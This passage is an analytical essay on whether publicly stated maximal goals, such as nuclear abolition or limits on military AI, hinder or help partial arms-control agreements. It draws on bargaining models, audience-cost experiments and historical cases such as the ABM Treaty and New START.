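# Stated maximal goals in negotiations and whether they hinder or help partial agreements

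## Stated goals, demands and partial agreements: the terms of the question

Governments and campaigns often declare an ultimate goal, such as a world without nuclear weapons, when the agreements within their reach cover far less, perhaps only a cap on one kind of missile or a ban on one kind of test. Negotiators and scholars have long disagreed about whether declaring the larger goal helps or hinders these partial agreements. Some argue that it hinders them because the other government stalls when it doubts that a small concession will satisfy the speaker, or demands more in return when it sees how badly the speaker wants a deal. Others argue that a party gets more by stating everything it wants than by making a modest request.

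Both positions appear in the debate over abolishing nuclear weapons. In *Is Exploring Abolition a Distraction or a Necessity?*, Perkovich and Acton (2010) sorted the replies to their earlier study of how abolition might work. Critics such as Ian Hore-Lacy and Frank Miller complained that such a distant prospect distracts officials from practical steps against nuclear terrorism and the spread of weapons to new states. Scott Sagan and James Doyle shared the worry but thought that talk of abolition could also motivate those steps. The writer Jonathan Schell went much further, arguing that without the clear goal governments would never find the will to get past half-measures. Perkovich and Acton sided with keeping the goal in view, but granted that small steps can do much good even without a final goal. A group of former senior American officials took Schell's side in the *Wall Street Journal*,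 in a passage that Larsen (2009) reprints in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*: "Without the bold vision, the actions will not be perceived as fair or urgent." Everyone in this exchange argued from judgement, without measuring anything.

The same dispute now arises over artificial intelligence. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, an understanding that appeared in no written statement from their talks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported this alongside a congresswoman's call to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends stating the full concern openly, because listeners notice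 embarrassment and take a danger more seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious. That may well be true of conversations, but a government with concessions to trade is a different kind of listener.

### End goals, demands and preconditions

An *end goal* is the final state of affairs a party publicly says it wants, whether or not it would settle for less now. A *demand* is what the party says it must get in the present negotiation. A *precondition* is something it requires before it will discuss or sign anything else. People on both sides of the dispute blur these distinctions, which matter because a state can want to eliminate a weapon and still sign an agreement that only halves its numbers. Any of the three is *maximal* when it is the most extreme option under consideration. Ronald Reagan's "zero option" of 1981 is hard to classify because it was maximal for one class of missile but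 partial for nuclear weapons as a whole.

A *partial agreement* limits some weapons, activities or quantities and leaves the rest unrestricted. The understanding between Trump and Xi is partial because it concerns one military use of AI and does not restrict the technology's development. A *staged agreement* is a planned sequence of partial limits, with or without an agreed end point.

Whether any deal is possible depends on what each side would accept. A party's *reservation value* is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal, and the *bargaining range* is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives a simple example. Two states must divide $100. Either can instead fight for the whole sum, at a cost of $20 to each and with an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Neither will take less than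 $30, and every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than war. But if each state is sure it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Only the states' beliefs differ between the two cases, and a public declaration can alter beliefs.

Reservation values also change during talks. *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities* (Iklé and Leites 1961) treats this change as the essence of negotiating, and Iklé and Leites use it to ask whether a party should ever make demands that it expects the other side to reject. In their example, two countries are negotiating the number of inspections in a disarmament treaty. Blue wants many and Red wants few. Blue would walk away from anything below 12 or 13, and it guesses that Red's ceiling is somewhere between 18 and 21. If Blue asks for 23, that is what Iklé and Leites call a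 sham demand. If it then comes down to 22, that is a sham concession, because Blue has given up nothing it expected to get.

Iklé and Leites saw good reasons for Blue to demand 23 inspections. Blue's guess about Red may be wrong. The demand may also change what Red will accept, and it hides Blue's own minimum and leaves Blue something to give up when custom calls for a concession. But Blue may struggle to rally its public behind the figure, and agreement may come later. Red may also decide that no deal is possible, or that Blue does not want one, and break off the talks. Iklé and Leites thought this danger might matter more between friendly countries than hostile ones. Both sides of the present dispute can find support in this list, but it covers only demands. Iklé and Leites did not analyse a government that says it hopes for 23 inspections one day but asks for 18 this year.

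### A worked example

Suppose negotiations between two states, A and B, could end in no deal, a partial limit on some weapon, or a full ban. A would like the ban best. B would gain a little from the limit and lose from the ban.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial limit | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Full ban | 10 | −3 | 7 |

If the two states can trade nothing else, only the partial limit suits both. A wants the ban in all three of the following cases. If A names the ban as its end goal but offers the limit, B will sign, provided that the announcement doesn't change B's valuation. If A demands the ban, B refuses. If A requires B to accept the ban before they discuss the limit, and B believes that accepting would bind it, B also refuses, and the two states forgo a joint gain of 8.

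Suppose the two sides can also trade *side payments*, which are concessions on another matter given to win agreement on this one. Fearon points out that states can in principle pay each other or link issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France, though domestic politics often interferes. Assume that the giver of a concession loses as much as the receiver gains. A would then give up to 6 for the limit, while B would sign for nothing and would even give up to 2 itself. Economists often set the payment using a benchmark that the mathematician John Nash derived in 1950. When the parties can divide the joint gain freely, each receives half of it, as the textbook chapter *Bargaining Theory* sets out. The joint gain here is 8, so A gives B 2, which leaves A with 6 − 2 = 4 and B with 2 + 2 = 4. The Nash split is the payment *t* that makes the product (6 − *t*)(2 + *t*) as large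 as possible. The product is 16 when *t* is 2 and only 12 when *t* is 0 or 4.

Side payments also make the full ban possible, since A gains 10 from it and B loses only 3. To split the joint gain of 7 equally, A would have to pay B 6.5, leaving each with 3.5. Both do better with the limit. Even a state that sincerely prefers a ban may therefore have good reason to pay for a smaller agreement, once it takes into account the payment a ban would require.

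Under one of the axioms behind Nash's result, removing an option that the parties would not have chosen leaves the outcome unchanged. The full ban is such an option in the example, so A should give up the same 2 for the limit whether it campaigns for a ban or never mentions one. Anyone who thinks that the declaration hurts or helps therefore has to say which of the numbers it changes. B may take A's enthusiasm for a ban as a sign that A values the limit at more than 6, and ask for more. A's leader may face an *audience cost*, the political damage at home from settling for less than he or she publicly promised, which makes the limit worth less to A. B may come to see the limit as the first step towards a ban and no longer value it at 2. Third parties matter too. Iklé and Leites observed that they tend to consider the midpoint between two opening positions fair, even when one side opened at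 the least it could accept. With more than two states, there can also be a *holdout*, a state whose participation matters and which refuses to join.

### Arms control and disarmament

The example puts the limit and the ban on a single scale, with A always wanting to go further along it, but many weapons negotiators do not think that way. Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons. Arms control means restraining their number, character or use for the sake of stability, and it can leave large arsenals in place. Larsen notes that it could even lead states to agree to more of some weapons, if the additions made war less likely in a crisis.

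The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave this idea its standard form in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their definition, which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), starts from the interests that enemies share in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls that this sounded strange at the time, because most people who worked on disarmament in the 1950s believed either that it had to wait for better relations between the superpowers or that it would bring them about. Schelling and Halperin found the common interest inside military policy itself, where the conflict seemed sharpest. Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) had already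 described the power to retaliate as "something to be enhanced, not degraded". According to Larsen, many disarmers regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause.

Their book named no end state, as Krepon remarks in *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). A government that thinks as they did may want only a treaty that protects both sides' retaliatory forces, and may consider abolition worse. If A values the limit at 6 and the ban at 1, A has no larger goal to declare. So whether an agreement counts as partial depends partly on whose aims it is measured against.

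*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) adds advantage to disarmament and stability as a motive for arms control. States seeking advantage use talks to hold back a rival's weapons while keeping their own options open. The three purposes go with different attitudes to small steps. Advocates of disarmament often support limited measures if they can see them as part of a longer programme. Advocates of stability tend to distrust such measures because they want the whole technical problem under control at once. Those who seek advantage treat an agreement as a tool to discard when circumstances change.

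People with opposed end goals can support the same agreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence bases each, later reduced to one. According to Maurer's reconstruction, the State Department and the arms control agency in the Nixon administration wanted to stop missile defences permanently because they thought them destabilising. The Pentagon's leaders wanted to hold the Soviets back until Congress would pay for a large American system. At one stage they pressed for four American bases to one Soviet base, but they eventually accepted equal limits, with a withdrawal clause and the freedom to continue research.

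### Telling cause from pretext

The ideal test would be to run the same negotiation twice, once with the end goal announced and once without. Experiments with volunteers can do roughly that for small stakes. For governments, the best available evidence comes from comparing similar talks and reading internal papers that show why a government refused. If announcing the goal did harm, those papers should show that the other side's stated aim led officials to reject a limit they otherwise wanted. If it helped, they should show officials accepting terms they had earlier turned down and giving the larger goal as a reason.

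Refusals are hard to interpret because parties that want no deal also make maximal proposals. Suppose B in fact values the limit at −1. It will refuse the limit whatever A says, and A's call for a ban gives it a respectable excuse. An outsider sees A call for a ban and B reject a limit, just as they would if A's call had scared off a willing partner. A can also hide its motives. If it secretly dislikes every deal, it can propose a full ban, count on B to refuse because B values a ban at −3, and take credit for having offered.

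In the 1950s both Washington and Moscow proposed plans for general and complete disarmament, and Krepon writes that each ordered the steps so that the other would object. Larsen attributes the lack of results in those years mainly to Soviet objections to the verification that the West thought essential. Both accounts are consistent with the failure of the talks, but they imply opposite lessons about the goal. If Krepon is right, the goal was largely for show, and dropping it would not by itself have produced a treaty.

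Negotiators face the same difficulty. *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (Nelson, 2018) lists the other side's sincerity in entering the talks among the things a delegation cannot observe. Time does not always resolve this uncertainty. The nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised long ago to pursue disarmament, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, members still disagree about whether the slow progress shows bad faith or is simply how major powers behave.

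The surviving record is also skewed, because successful talks leave a treaty, ratification hearings and memoirs, while failed ones often leave little beyond public speeches, where maximal language is most common. Maurer adds that historians have few documents from the Soviet side, so for many Cold War cases they can check only one government's motives and must guess at the other's. Even a finished treaty can mislead. Maurer notes that historians paid little attention to the Pentagon's push for unequal missile defences because the final text gave both countries the same number of bases.

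The most useful cases are those where a government drops or softens its end goal partway through the talks but keeps its offer the same. If the other side then signs, the goal was probably the obstacle, but if it raises a new objection, the goal was probably a pretext for refusing. Such cases are rare, and leaders, budgets and military balances usually change around the same time.

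## What a declared goal tells the other side, and how it binds the speaker

A public goal can change what the other government believes about the speaker and what the speaker's own leader can accept. Scholars treat the first effect as signalling and the second as commitment. Most of their work concerns demands that states make in a crisis, when the alternative to a deal is war, so it needs some adapting to fit a government that hopes for an eventual ban but offers a limit now.

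### When demands reveal nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no penalty for the speaker and changes no one's options. In the 1995 article that supplied the $100 example, Fearon showed that demands of this kind may carry no information. Suppose state A would get $30 from fighting, but B thinks the figure might be as high as $50. B makes one offer, which A must take or leave. If A could convince B that the figure was $50, B would offer $50 to avoid a war. A would therefore claim $50 whether its true figure was $30 or $50, so B ignores the claim.

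In Fearon's set-up, an A that really needs $50 has no reason to prove it. Even if B believed the claim, it would offer only $50, which A could have got by fighting. B keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war, because B makes the only offer and the sum can be divided down to the last dollar.

### How a large demand can show resolve

The political scientist Robert Trager thought few real negotiations look like this. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) analyses a dispute in which the only possible peaceful settlements are a small, medium or large concession by one state (the target) to another (the signaller). Each state knows the least it would accept rather than fight, but not the other's minimum. The signaller states a demand, the target chooses a settlement, and the signaller then accepts it or goes to war.

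Trager found that a larger demand shows greater resolve when two conditions hold. Both sides must share in the gain from avoiding conflict, so that a compromise is worth having, and the target must be less likely to accept the larger demand, even if it believes the threat behind it. Under these conditions, a state that asks for everything risks losing a compromise it might have had.

A later version of the argument, Trager's chapter *The Scope of Demands*, includes a simulation whose figures show the trade-off. The three settlements give the signaller 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 of the prize, and war is worth 0.35 to it. There is a 20 per cent chance that the target would grant the large concession if pressed, a 40 per cent chance that it would go no further than the middling one, and a 40 per cent chance that it would not go even that far. Now take a signaller of moderate resolve. It values the middling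 settlement at 0.54 and the large one at 0.77, and it would fight if offered only the small one. Its two possible demands are worth, on average:

- demand the middling concession: 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.46
- demand the large concession: 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.43

The large demand does worse because of the targets in the middle group. They would have granted half, but if they hear that half will not prevent a war, they see no point in granting it. The moderate signaller therefore asks for half, and a signaller that would never fight makes the same calculation. Only a state that would rather fight than take half demands the large concession, so a target that hears the demand can be sure the threat is genuine.

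In 1859 Austria refused a compromise under which it and Piedmont-Sardinia would both have drawn back their forces, and insisted that Piedmont disarm first. The British ambassador in Vienna concluded that there was no hope of Austria accepting anything less. As Trager reconstructs his reasoning, Austria had given up a settlement that Piedmont was much more likely to accept, so Austria must have cared a great deal about the difference. Trager sees the same logic in February 1991, when Iraq offered to leave Kuwait in 21 days and the United States insisted on seven, too few for the Iraqi army to take its equipment with it. Iraq was unlikely to agree, so the demand made sense only if the United States cared enough about weakening the Iraqi army to risk getting no withdrawal at all.

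A compromise offer, by contrast, makes the signaller look weaker. Suppose the target initially sees a 30 per cent chance that the signaller would never fight, a 50 per cent chance that it is moderate and a 20 per cent chance that it is fully resolved. A demand for half rules out the last possibility. The chance that the signaller would never fight rises to 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5 per cent, so the target has more reason to think the smallest concession might be enough. The signaller makes the offer anyway because 0.46 is better than 0.43.

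States make middling demands when they doubt that the other side will give them everything. If the chance of a soft target in the simulation rises from 20 to 40 per cent, while the middle group stays at 40, the maximal demand is worth 0.52 to the moderate signaller and the middling demand 0.50. The moderate signaller then makes the maximal demand too, and the target can no longer tell it from a resolved one. A maximal demand is therefore most informative about the signaller's resolve when the target is least likely to grant it.

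Officials do sometimes reason in this way. Trager studied internal British government documents from 1855 to 1914 and recorded how their writers drew conclusions from private diplomacy. According to *The Scope of Demands*, almost 5 per cent of the inferences rested on the observation that a state's high demands put an agreement at risk, which suggests that diplomats usually had other evidence. In another 12 per cent, the British judged that an offer of concessions was sincere. They also treated concessions as a sign of more to come. In 1912, for example, they took Russia's tepid support for Serbia as anxiety to stay out of a European war and thought Russia might concede further.

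### Why an end goal reveals less than a demand

In this account, B learns something from A's maximal demand because A risked losing a compromise by making it. A government that names a ban as its end goal but offers a limit in the same speech hasn't taken that risk.

In the earlier example, A values the limit at 6 and the ban at 10. If A sees a 20 per cent chance that B would accept the ban and a 60 per cent chance that it would accept the limit, then, ignoring side payments for now, demanding the ban and refusing anything less is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to A, while asking for the limit is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. If A instead valued the limit at 1, demanding the ban would still be worth 2, but asking for the limit would be worth only 0.6. So if A really does refuse to discuss a limit, B can conclude that A cares little for limits. If A merely says that it hopes for a ban in the end, B can conclude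 almost nothing, because A would lose nothing by saying so whether or not it valued the limit, and neither would a government that had no interest in a ban but wanted praise.

B does learn something from A's offer of the limit. This offer is the moderate message in Trager's model, and B may infer from it that A would accept even less. But the offer would have given the same impression if A had never mentioned a ban. If B hardens its terms after such a speech, observers may therefore blame the call for a ban when the offer of the limit was responsible.

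Trager's model fits arms control only loosely. Its two states want opposite things at every point, and one of them can start a war, whereas A and B both gain from the limit and carry on as before if they fail to agree. Some governments have also done more than declare an end goal. One that has pursued a ban for decades, spent public money on it and lost votes over it has shown that it cares, because a government that did not care would have given up. B can also infer from A's goal what A will ask for once the limit is in force, but worry about those later demands would make B wary even if B knew exactly how A valued the limit today.

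### Tying one's hands

A declaration that tells B nothing new can still change the outcome if it means A's leader would lose something by settling for less. Schelling made this case in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer merely says he will go no higher, nobody will believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who can see the bet, and who would accept $16,000 if there were no better offer, has to accept that price.

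Governments can make similar commitments to their own voters. A leader who has promised the public a certain result can truthfully tell the other side that accepting less would be ruinous at home. Reagan's public promise not to give up missile defence bound him in this way. Schelling also recognized that talks may end in stalemate if both parties bind themselves, or if one binds itself to something the other cannot grant.

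Whether the pledge helps depends on what the leader pledges. In the earlier example, A paid B 2 for the limit, and each side gained 4. Suppose that B's legislature would reject a full ban whatever A paid for it, but A's leader publicly promises the ban and faces an audience cost of *c* for accepting anything less. The limit is then worth 6 − *c* to that leader, so the joint gain falls from 8 to 8 − *c* and each side receives 4 − *c*/2. With *c* at 3, each gets 2.5. Once *c* exceeds 8, there is no joint gain left to share and the deal fails. Without side payments, it would fail once *c* exceeded 6.

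The payment from A to B also shrinks, from 2 to 2 − *c*/2. With *c* at 3, A pays only 0.5, so in a sense the promise has won A better terms. But A's leader has lost 3 in standing at home to save 1.5 in concessions, and a historian who had only the text of the treaty might miss that loss.

B might instead be willing to accept the ban in return for compensation, which brings a joint gain of 7 and no domestic penalty for A's leader. The parties would then switch from the limit to the ban once *c* passed 1, and each would get 3.5. The promise would have produced the larger agreement, but both sides would be slightly worse off than if A's leader had made no promise and signed the limit.

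A narrower pledge works better for A. Suppose A's leader promises nothing about a ban but commits firmly to paying B no more than 1 for the limit. B still gains 3 on those terms, so it signs, and A gets 5 instead of 4. As with Schelling's buyer, the pledge helps because B can satisfy it within the bargaining range.

But B can also publicly insist on a total gain of 5. The two claims would then add up to 10, when only 8 is available, and both sides would get nothing if neither leader could back down.

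In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005), Leventoğlu and Tarar studied leaders who can break a public commitment but are hurt politically if they do. They found that a commitment gives a leader leverage under these conditions. But when both leaders would lose fairly similar amounts by backing down, they end up in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by committing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither committed. This happens in the example if each leader would lose 0.3 by breaking a pledge. Each cell gives A's gain first and then B's.

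| | B makes no pledge | B pledges to get 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no pledge | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| A pledges to pay no more than 1 | 5, 3 | 3.7, 3.7 |

If both sides pledge, both break their pledges and split the 7.4 that remains after the two penalties. Each gets 3.7, when it could have had 4 if neither had pledged. But A does better by pledging whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B doesn't pledge, and 3.7 instead of 3 if B does. The same is true for B. They still reach a deal, which they would not if the pledges were unbreakable.

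In *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (2009), Tarar and Leventoğlu extended the argument to crises and showed that commitments on both sides can lead to war even when neither government is mistaken about the other. In the $100 dispute, suppose fighting is worth $30 to each state, both leaders have promised to bring home $60, and each would suffer $35 in political damage for accepting less. An even split is then worth $50 − $35 = $15 to each, and if one gets $60, the other is left with $40 − $35 = $5. In every possible settlement, at least one leader prefers to fight.

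Both articles give leaders a reason to negotiate in secret, since voters who were not told what to expect do not penalize a leader for accepting less. A government can still campaign openly for an end goal such as abolition while keeping its position in the current talks confidential. Voters would penalize it for a partial agreement only if they had understood the goal as a promise to refuse anything smaller.

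Even Schelling's basic claim that constraints at home bring leverage abroad depends on how voters judge their leaders. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models a foreign power that asks a government to concede either one third or two thirds of some policy. A dovish leader would accept either, but a hawk would accept only one third, so the foreign power usually asks less of the hawk. The exception is when voters consider what each candidate would do after the election. If the government has already conceded two thirds, a hawk could credibly threaten to walk out and renegotiate the concession down to nothing, while a dove would be stuck with it. This makes the hawk more attractive to voters, so a hawk in office may concede two thirds to get re-elected to renegotiate it.

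### Do voters punish leaders who settle for less?

All of this assumes that *c* exists and is large enough to matter. The best-known measurement comes from Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), a survey experiment on 1,127 American adults. They read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some learned that the president had stayed out, and others that the president had threatened to use force and then not done so. Disapproval of the president's handling of the matter was 33 per cent in the first group and 49 per cent in the second. The invader's success was the same in both stories, so the unfulfilled threat alone raised disapproval by 16 percentage points.

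Part of that penalty may be for making the threat in the first place, rather than for going back on it. Kertzer and Brutger tried to separate the two in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) and concluded that experiments of this design probably overstate how much people mind inconsistency. But there is evidence that people do mind it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues found in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that presidents lost support both for abandoning a threat and for entering a conflict they had promised to stay out of, though abandoning the threat hurt them more.

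A leader deciding whether to settle also has to consider how voters would react to the alternatives. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, by Trager and Lynn Vavreck, used two large experiments on representative samples to measure approval of the president after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. This is the right comparison for the bargaining models, because a leader who would lose more support by fighting, or by coming home with nothing, is not really bound by a declared goal.

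These studies mostly concern military threats. Someone who promised a complete ban and signs a partial treaty has delivered something, and voters may see it as progress. Chaudoin's experiment on trade agreements, in *Promises or policies?*, is closer to this situation. People with no opinion on trade reacted strongly when they learned that their leader's decision broke an agreement, while those who already favoured or opposed free trade reacted only mildly. If disarmament works the same way, committed supporters of a ban will judge a partial limit mainly by whether they think it does any good. Some may decide it is a sell-out, but the broken promise would not be their main complaint.

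Brutger (2020), in *The Power of Compromise*, found that leaders can also reduce or even remove the public constraint by proposing the compromise themselves. Liberals were more willing to support compromise than conservatives, which in the United States gives Republican presidents more room to make one. A president who announces a limit as his own first step towards abolition probably faces a smaller penalty than one who demands abolition and then accepts a foreign proposal for less. On this evidence, the penalty *c* is real but moderate, and it depends a good deal on how the leader presented the goal beforehand.

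### Large demands in the historical record

If maximal demands cause negotiations to fail, large demands should fail more often than small ones. The main collections of cases cover demands backed by force, a harsher setting than a disarmament conference, and even there it is difficult to compare large demands with small ones.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 episodes in which one state threatened to attack another unless it changed something. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4 per cent. Democracies succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time and other governments 42.1 per cent, which counts against the idea that leaders gain much leverage by binding themselves in front of voters. Sechser sorted the demands by subject, such as territory or policy, rather than by size. The most extreme category is probably the removal of a leader or official, which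 appears in only 23 episodes.

Challengers that outspent the target on their armed forces succeeded in 36.2 per cent of episodes, against 59.6 per cent for other challengers. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser suggests that strong states fail more often because they ask for more. Suppose a coercer and its target dispute something worth 100, and the coercer has an even chance of winning a war. A tough target would lose 10 by fighting, so it would give up as much as 60 to avoid war. A weak target would lose 30, so it would give up as much as 80. The coercer cannot tell which it faces, but thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the target is tough.

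If war would cost the coercer 20, fighting is worth 30 to it. A demand for 80 is then worth 0.55 × 80 + 0.45 × 30 = 57.5 on average. A demand for 60 is certain to succeed, so the coercer asks for 60. If the coercer grows stronger, so that war would cost it only 10, the demand for 80 is worth 0.55 × 80 + 0.45 × 40 = 62, and the coercer makes it. It now fails 45 per cent of the time, but its average gain rises from 60 to 62. By the same reasoning, a coercer that is nearly certain the target is tough will make the smaller demand, and an observer will see threats succeed against the states most determined to resist.

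States tend to make large demands when they expect the other side to be weak, so large demands have probably failed less often than they would have if states chose the size of their demands at random. A simple comparison of success rates would then make large demands look less harmful than they are.

Insincere demands distort the record in the other direction, making large demands look more harmful than they are. Haun (2010), in *On Death Ground*, studied 116 crises between great powers and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003 and concluded that coercion succeeded in just over half. (He counted limited uses of force as well as threats, which may explain some of the gap between his figure and Sechser's.) He attributes many of the failures to demands so large that conceding would endanger the weaker state, its regime or its leader, which a target will resist if it has the means. But he also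 argues that some great powers chose demands they expected the target to refuse because they wanted a justification for war, and he includes the American demand in 1990 that Iraq leave Kuwait. No smaller demand would have produced a settlement in such cases, but Sechser deliberately kept them in his data, arguing that their insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight.

The political scientist Reid Pauly has argued that the size of a demand may matter less than what happens to the target after it complies. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book on coercion, he writes that threats work only if the target believes that complying will spare it the punishment. He acknowledges some support for size as a rival explanation in his cases, which cover efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The two explanations are hard to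 separate because a coercer that drops a demand for regime change is both asking for less and giving the target's leaders a reason to think they will survive if they comply.

Pauly explains the South African case through what he calls entangled demands, where one punishment enforces several demands at once. In the 1970s and 1980s, foreign governments wanted South Africa to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to end apartheid, and the same sanctions enforced both demands. Records and testimony from South African leaders show that they refused to sign in part because they believed the sanctions would continue until apartheid ended. They might have met the limited nuclear demand on its own. Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each demand, so that the target gets some relief for meeting one of them. A coercer can do that without giving up the larger goal.

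## Paying for an agreement one is known to want

South Africa's leaders faced sanctions, but in most arms control talks neither side can punish the other for refusing, so a government that wants an agreement has to offer something in return. A common warning is therefore that a government that publicly states a large goal will reveal how badly it wants a deal, and the other government will demand more in return. Diplomats call the eager party the *demandeur*, French for the one who asks, and most would rather the other side were in that position.

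### How eagerness raises the price

The warning depends on several assumptions. B must learn something new from A's public goal about what A would give for the agreement now under negotiation, not only about what A ultimately hopes for. A must value that agreement more than B does, and B must lose no more than A by holding out. A must also have something that B wants and be able to hand it over. If all this is true, B can demand a concession from A in return for a limit that B would have signed without one.

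In the running example, B gains 2 from the partial limit. Suppose B thinks that A gains only 3. B then estimates the joint gain at 5, an even split gives each side 2.5, and A pays B 0.5. If B knows that A gains 6, A pays 2, as before. With an even split, A pays half the difference between what B thinks A gains and what B itself gains.

| What B thinks the limit is worth to A | A's payment to B | What A keeps, if the limit is really worth 6 |
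|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 (B pays A) | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |

A's campaign for a ban could raise or lower B's estimate of how much A values a limit. B may reason that a government so worried about a weapon would welcome any restriction on it. But if A's leaders keep calling everything short of abolition useless, B may decide that A gains only 1 from the limit. B would then be the eager party and would have to make the concessions.

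In all these cases the two sides still sign. They may fail to when B has to name a price without being sure how much A values the limit. Suppose B knows that the limit is worth either 3 or 6 to A, and can make one final offer. If B asks for 3, A will pay in either case, and B ends up with 2 + 3 = 5. If B asks for 6, it ends up with 2 + 6 = 8 if the limit is worth 6 to A, and nothing if it is worth 3. With even odds, asking for 6 is worth an average of 0.5 × 8 = 4, so B asks for 3. If a speech by A's leader convinces B that there is a 70 per cent chance the limit is worth 6 to A, asking for 6 is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and B does so. If the limit is worth 6 to A, A then loses the 3 it would have kept, and there is now a 30 per cent chance of no deal.

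### The role of patience

The price also depends on how long each side can wait. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum until one of them accepts. Delay makes the sum worth less to both. Let a gain that arrives one round later be worth a fraction *a* of its present value to A, and a fraction *b* to B. When A proposes, it needs to offer B only as much as B could get by refusing and making its own proposal a round later. B makes the same calculation about A. If A keeps a share *x* when it proposes, and B keeps a share *y* when it proposes, then

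- 1 − *x* = *b* × *y*
- 1 − *y* = *a* × *x*

which together give *x* = (1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*).

Suppose A makes the first offer on how to split the joint gain of 8. If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, A keeps about 4.2 and pays B 1.8. If A is less patient, with *a* at 0.8, it keeps about 2.9 and pays 3.1. Rubinstein also studied players who lose a fixed amount each round. In that case, even a slight difference in their losses gives all or nearly all of the gain to the player who loses less. If A loses 0.2 per round and B loses 0.1, A keeps only 0.1 of the 8 and pays 5.9. If the two losses are swapped, A keeps all 8, so B pays A its entire gain of 2.

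A government therefore weakens its bargaining position more by saying that it needs an agreement soon than by saying that it wants a very large one eventually. A leader who hopes for abolition in a grandchild's lifetime does not seem to be in a hurry. The other side can demand more concessions from a leader who calls a danger urgent or has promised a signing ceremony before an election.

In Rubinstein's model, each player knows how patient the other is, and they settle in the first round. The model can explain why an eager government concedes more, but not why the other side stalls. Explaining the stalling requires at least one side to be uncertain about something, as B was when it had to guess between 3 and 6.

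### When eagerness costs little

A speech cannot reveal what the other side already knows. Governments read each other's budgets, count votes in each other's legislatures and remember earlier talks. In 1969 the American missile-defence system Safeguard survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. Woolf (2020) argues in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* that Soviet leaders probably knew how thin the support was and may have discounted the system as a bargaining chip.

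A pays nothing for being eager when B wants the limit just as much. If the limit is worth 6 to each, neither pays the other. A therefore has a reason to campaign in public, since the campaign may make the limit more valuable to B's voters and officials. If it raises B's gain from 2 to 4, A's payment falls from 2 to 1.

If A has no way to compensate B, B signs anyway. But in practice B can often get compensation through the terms of the treaty, for instance by insisting on fewer inspections. A may also make concessions to legislators at home, as when the Obama administration promised senators money for nuclear modernisation while it sought their votes for New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

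The later history of New START shows how hard it can be to win concessions in return for an agreement the other side is known to want. By 2020 Russia was openly asking for an extension. The Arms Control Association reported that the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said the extension's length would depend on Russian flexibility. Russia's deputy foreign minister replied, in remarks carried by SpaceWar, that his country wanted the extension but was "not ready to pay any price for that". Russia did offer that October to freeze warhead numbers for a year. A few months later, a new American president took office and extended the treaty for five years without the concessions Billingslea had wanted.

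In 2023 the positions were reversed. Washington wanted inspections to resume, but President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. According to HIIA's *The Potential Extension of New START*, Putin would consider returning only if the United States ended its military support for Ukraine and if Britain and France joined the arms control talks. He may have expected concessions, or he may have wanted a way out of the treaty. Either way, he asked for far more than an American government would give for inspections.

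A seller can also misjudge what the buyer wants most. In late 1999 the Clinton administration wanted Russia to agree to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty so that the United States could build a limited national defence. In return it offered deeper cuts in offensive weapons, shared early-warning data and interceptor technology. Albertson (2024) recounts that Putin turned this down and tied START II, an arms reduction treaty that had awaited Russian ratification since 1993, to the survival of the ABM Treaty. He told the Russian parliament that the link would be unbreakable. If Washington refused to keep the ABM Treaty, he expected the world to blame the Americans. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect. Albertson calls Putin's strategy an overreach because Washington wanted START II but wanted missile defences more.

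### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

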